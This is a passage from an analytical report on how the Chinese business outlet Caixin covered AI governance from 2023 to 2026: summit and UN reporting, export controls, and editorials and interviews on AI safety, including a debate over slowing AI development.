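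The last of these is the most useful for judging Caixin. The Shanghai news outlet The Paper (澎湃) wrote the article, and Huanqiu, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, republished it. The article relies on Xinhua for China's part in the summit, but it also reports that Britain and the United States had different regulatory priorities and that researchers disagreed sharply about the risk. If a Chinese newsroom could lead with the risk of catastrophe, and a party-controlled site could republish the article, then Caixin was probably free to publish something similar. A general ban on the subject wouldn't explain a missing Caixin report.

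### The Geneva talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and the first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter that translated the Chinese foreign ministry's account, summed up the result as "very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome". Yang Tao, the ministry's head of North American and Oceanian affairs, was China's co-chair. The CAC, which supervises Caixin, was among the other Chinese agencies on the White House (2024) list of participants.

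Each government published its own account of the talks. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports Washington's account, in which American envoys raised concerns about the misuse of AI by China and others. Beijing stressed its protest against American restrictions. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (Global Times, 2024) includes this protest near the top, while *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (CGTN, 2024), which the Chinese government's English website carried, opens by describing an exchange on risks, governance and economic development. State media could therefore present the talks as a story about AI risk or about relations with Washington.

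It isn't known which of them Caixin chose. Two English searches and one Chinese search found no Caixin report on the meeting, but this search was less thorough than the one for Bletchley.

### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one on 1 July. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) explains that the Chinese resolution aims to narrow the divide between countries that can build and use AI and those that can't. Both resolutions are non-binding and passed by consensus, and China and the United States each co-sponsored the other's. Fortune (2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters the two were complementary. He called the American resolution "more general" and said the Chinese one focused on "capacity building",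 meaning help for developing countries with skills and technology.

Even so, news outlets interpreted the July vote differently. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) presented it as the latest round in a "tug of war" between Beijing and Washington, although it mentioned the American co-sponsorship. The report in *Fortune* described two rivals cooperating on first steps. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) led with the resolution's unanimous adoption and China's authorship.

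A single search in English found no Caixin report on the July resolution. The Chinese edition has not been searched for one, and neither edition has been searched for reports on the March resolution. The search therefore provides almost no evidence of whether Caixin cared more about access for developing countries or about rivalry with Washington.

### October 2026: China proposes controls of its own

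Caixin's coverage can be compared with Xinhua's on a later case, from after the 2023 to 2025 period, but not on Bletchley. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. They would ban the export of 14, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences for the other 26, including AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreign customers use it through an app or an API.

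The headline, standfirst and opening paragraphs of Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) are free, and most of the text in those paragraphs is official. Caixin's sentences on the 14 banned and 26 restricted technologies are almost word for word the commerce ministry's answers to questions, which Wallstreetcn reprinted in *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). Xinhua used the same sentences but published two hours after Caixin, so both newsrooms must have worked from the ministry's text.

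Caixin added its own wording at the top of the article, where the first sentence reports that China is strengthening export controls (出口管制) on key technologies. The ministry described the revision as routine management of the technology trade, not directed at any country. Liu and Lu had also used 管制 for Washington's restrictions on Nvidia, so Caixin used the same term for both governments. Its Chinese headline overstated the facts by saying that China was restricting or banning these exports, without the word "proposed" that Wallstreetcn kept in its headline and Caixin Global included in the English one.

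The standfirst, written for companies, reports that the restrictions apply to AI models with more than two trillion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). It adds that models already released as open source are exempt and that future open-source releases can get automatic licences. Xinhua's long article covers the open-source provisions but omits the size threshold.

Xinhua gives much more space to the ministry's reasons. The ministry argued, in substance, that terrorists or other hostile groups might get hold of dangerous tools and that AI must always remain under human control. Caixin's free text includes neither argument, though the subscriber text may. Caixin's opening in 2023 also left out Washington's security reason for its chip controls. In both openings, Caixin put the scope of the rules ahead of each government's case for them, though two openings three years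 apart are a small sample.

The same page links to an earlier Caixin story from 28 September 2026, when China and the United States agreed to set up a new AI dialogue. Its headline lists a deal on reciprocal tariff cuts first, then the AI dialogue, then additional flights.

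## Editorials, commentary and interviews on AI governance

Caixin seldom judges China's AI rules in its news reports, but it ran at least two editorials on AI in early 2024. Only subscribers can read them in full, and the free paragraphs give Caixin's position but little of its reasoning.

### Two editorials from early 2024

Caixin published *A Clear-Eyed Approach to Dealing With AI* (2024) on 2 January, six weeks after OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. In the two paragraphs that are free to read, Caixin calls the episode a "palace drama" and writes that AI holds "opportunities and risks, self-harm and salvation". It advises readers to examine all possibilities soberly and not to trust blindly in optimism or "succumb to doomsday predictions".

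This advice is more an attitude than a policy. Caixin mentions no rule, law or government in the free text, and people who wanted a pause in AI development could accept the advice as easily as people who wanted no rules at all. Caixin evidently expected its readers to know that some people feared catastrophe from AI. It treated that fear as one of two opposite mistakes but didn't explain in the free text why it was wrong.

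Caixin turned to policy eight weeks later, in *Catching Up in the Global AI Development and Regulation Race* (2024). The summary line calls it "imperative for China to catch up" in both developing and regulating AI. The only free paragraph gives a foreign example of each: Sora, OpenAI's new model for making videos from written prompts, and the European Union's AI Act, which Caixin calls the world's first comprehensive AI law. Caixin concludes that China should develop and regulate AI in parallel, so that each supports the other.

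Nine days before the editorial, Caixin had explained the European law in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act to Take Effect in the First Half* (2024), an AI-translated magazine report. According to the report's opening summary, the law sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, puts strict duties on the high-risk ones and bans a few practices, such as indiscriminate facial recognition.

The February editorial warns that China could fall behind, which is an odd worry to apply to regulation. China's rules for generative AI had been in force for six months, while the European law had not yet taken effect. China was behind only in lacking a single law covering all kinds of AI. The comparison therefore suggests that Caixin favoured such a law, although the freely available text doesn't ask for one.

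The idea of a race doesn't show that China needed to hurry either, because a country that legislates late can copy what has worked elsewhere and leave out what hasn't. In July 2026 Caixin listed an opinion piece whose headline described a "hasty about-turn" (仓促转身) on the EU's AI Act. Caixin may have answered this objection, and explained how regulation helps development, in the subscriber-only part of the 2024 editorial. Clear rules can help companies plan, but China's filing process shows that rules can also delay a launch.

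In the free paragraph, Caixin refers to the United States only through Sora, as the competitor setting the pace. It doesn't discuss cooperation with Washington there, although the Bletchley declaration was less than four months old.

### A legal scholar on what officials may delegate

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, was more worried about governments using AI badly than about China's place in an AI race. Caixin's journal *Comparative Studies* (比较) published his essay in Chinese in its first issue of 2025, and Caixin's website has the full conclusion for free. In April, Caixin Global published a weekend long read, *Why, When, and How to Regulate AI* (2025), which is almost certainly the same essay, with one free paragraph and an AI-generated summary.

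Chesterman starts with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. In the 1942 science fiction story that introduced them, two of the laws conflict and leave a robot stuck. He argues that broad principles such as "do no harm" give no answer when every choice does some harm, so regulators have to move from ethics to law.

He doesn't want law for everything. People often exaggerate the need for new AI rules, Chesterman writes in the conclusion, and he thinks it sensible to go through fields one by one to see where existing law falls short. He makes an exception for two aims, human control and transparency, which he thinks do need some rules that apply across the board:

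- limits on the kinds of AI system that anyone may develop, with lethal autonomous weapons as the clearest case;
- limits on public officials' power to hand decisions to AI, and on their use of opaque procedures;
- impact assessments, audits and an AI ombudsman, so that people can trace harm to a person or company that can answer for it.

Chesterman makes the best argument about officials, writing that in the public sector, restricting what they may delegate matters more than restricting how the software behaves. His reference list includes cases that support this, among them an Australian debt-collection scheme, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and a British grading algorithm. In each case, a government used the technology badly. China's Interim Measures deal with companies that serve the public, so his argument draws the attention of a Chinese journal's readers to government use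 of AI, which those rules largely do not cover.

He is less persuasive on what people should be allowed to build. Autonomous weapons are, as he says, an easy moral case, and they don't help a regulator decide whether to stop a company from training a very capable general model. For harder cases he offers the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger doesn't justify inaction, but only as "a line of thought" (一种思路). The AI-generated summary of the English version suggests he thinks a ban on general AI research wouldn't work.

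The essay was also written some time before it was published. The latest dated items in its references are from March and April 2023, including a report on the CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, and the AI-generated summary still refers to a "draft" European act. Chesterman was therefore not commenting on the rules China adopted. He expects laws to vary between jurisdictions, and in the conclusion he does not recommend a general AI law for China or discuss US-China cooperation.

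Chesterman, rather than Caixin, made the proposals. A short search found no Caixin commentary by, or interview with, a scientist, diplomat, executive or investor from 2023 to 2025, but Caixin could easily have published dozens that the search missed.

### Extreme risk before 2026

Loss of human control over AI gets little attention in the freely available material from these years. The January 2024 editorial touches on it in the phrase about doomsday, and the February editorial doesn't mention it. In Chesterman's case, the AI-generated summary mentions the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but doesn't give his opinion of the letter. His conclusion calls for human control but doesn't describe how people might lose it.

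Caixin does not mention fraud, copyright, jobs or privacy in the freely available text of either 2024 editorial. The only specific worry it expresses there is about China lagging behind. These few paragraphs are too few to reliably rank the risks by how much Caixin cared about them.

People in China could discuss catastrophic AI risk. Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined CnAISDA, set up as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and found that its experts "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". It also cited a recent speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that they might be influencing the leadership. So by mid-2025, a Chinese editor who wanted to write about these risks could have quoted people with official standing.

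### The editorials of July and September 2026

Caixin Weekly published at least three editorials on AI between July and September 2026. Only the title of the August editorial, on protecting personal information, was available for this report. More of the text of the other two is openly available.

The July editorial, titled "Improving the rules for artificial intelligence" (完善人工智能规则), followed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In the summary line, Caixin treats settling disputes over AI as a matter of improving how human society governs itself. The free paragraph's main example is finance, where it reports business leaders' concerns about ethics, model security and data handling. It ends by saying that AI is new and needs better rules and stronger governance.

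English readers will find it harder to recognise the same text as Caixin's own view, because the 2024 pieces were labelled "Editorial" but Caixin's *Refining the Rules of AI* (2026) is labelled only "Opinion". In its summary line, Caixin calls for regulation to become "more precise" as AI advances faster. More precise rules could be stricter or looser, and the free text in either language doesn't show which Caixin wants. It also doesn't mention a general AI law or loss of control.

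The September editorial, "Rather than call for a slowdown, hold firmly to the AI safety baseline" (与其呼吁减速 不如严守AI安全底线), centers on loss of control. It opens with China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee issued on 14 September. Caixin praises the framework for shifting its focus from the content that models produce to every stage of the operation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and calls it a Chinese contribution to global governance.

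The second free paragraph covers "AI safety anxiety" overseas. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for slower growth in what AI models can do. Caixin fairly explains his reasoning, which is that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, so progress could speed up until people no longer understand the systems and lose control of them. It adds that Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and that some American politicians and business figures did not want to "slam on the brakes".

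Caixin's headline presents a slowdown and a safety baseline as alternatives, but a government could have both. A baseline is also useful only if regulators can update it and check compliance before the technology moves on, and Amodei argues that AI may soon leave them less time to do so. The free text doesn't answer this argument. According to Caixin's summary line, the framework would give today's AI "room for error" (容错空间) and raise the ceiling for tomorrow's. Room for error makes sense for a faulty product or a data leak, because people can repair the damage afterward, but they might not be able to if they lost control of a powerful system. The subscriber-only part presumably explains why a baseline is preferable, and that explanation would need to address this difference.

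The September editorial takes the same basic position as those of 2024. Caixin still distances itself from predictions of doom and still wants development and regulation to advance together. In the free text, it traces the framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which has a principle of giving equal weight to development and security, and links to Caixin's own page on the initiative, dated 18 October 2023. Rejecting a slowdown also follows fairly naturally from wanting China to catch up, since a country that thinks it is behind has little reason to want everyone to stop where they are.

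Caixin's coverage had changed in two ways. It now described how humans might lose control of AI, whereas in January 2024 it had offered only a phrase about doomsday. It also presented China as a country with a framework to offer the world, rather than a latecomer that should learn from Europe's progress, and attributed the anxiety about AI to other countries. The second change may be partly one of vocabulary, since 中国方案, the phrase for a Chinese contribution, is official. Caixin's interest in the American warning seems genuine, because the same issue carried a feature on Anthropic with "whistleblower" (吹哨人) in the headline.

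Yicai, a rival business outlet, took the warning much less seriously that week than Caixin did in its free paragraph. Yicai's *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026), an editorial that is free in full, compares the fear of losing control to early anxiety about steam engines and cars, and concludes that people should keep guiding AI forward rather than slow it down. The comparison misses Amodei's concern, because steam engines never helped to design better steam engines. Yicai argues that different kinds of AI risk need different policies, but it proposes remedies only for everyday risks, such as deciding who is liable when a personal AI agent causes a dispute and who owns the data it uses.

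### Interviews and commentary from 2026

Two specialists whom Caixin interviewed in 2026 also preferred tolerating some accidents to waiting for perfect safety. In July, an expert whose name Caixin writes as 克莱尔 recommended thinking about AI the way the aviation industry thinks about flying. According to Caixin's summary line, the expert would put less effort into trying to make a model absolutely harmless and more into building a system that can recover after an accident. Aviation did become safer by studying crashes, but that approach works only if the industry survives each accident and can learn from it.

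In October Caixin interviewed the scientist and educator Gong Ke (龚克) under a headline that called not developing AI "the greatest insecurity" (最大的不安全). According to the summary line, he argues that people cannot demand absolute safety and stand still until they get it. He favours agile governance, meaning rules that regulators adjust as they learn, and wants engineers to build ethical principles into their designs. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for zero risk, but Amodei, as Caixin had reported a month earlier, was asking only for a slower pace. Xu Luyi conducted both interviews, so their similarity may partly reflect one reporter's choice of guests.

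Lan Jie and He Yujie make the clearest argument on cooperation with the United States in a signed commentary of August 2026. In its summary line, they call for channels of dialogue and guardrails against risk even while the two countries compete, because both would benefit and strategic stability depends on it. According to a photo caption in the commentary, China's filing, security assessments and labels mainly address malicious use and technical failure, two categories from the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries. These tools have only begun to address wider social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI, according to the same caption.

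The caption overstates what filing and labelling do about technical failure, a category in which the international report includes loss of control. Filing seems to test mainly what a chatbot says, and a label on a video does nothing to keep a system under control. But the limits of these tools support the case for talks, because they apply to services offered in China and give Beijing no say over a dangerous model that an American company develops and uses at home. Caixin ran the commentary again on 4 September in its journal *China Reform* (中国改革), three and a half weeks before the two governments agreed to set up a new AI dialogue.
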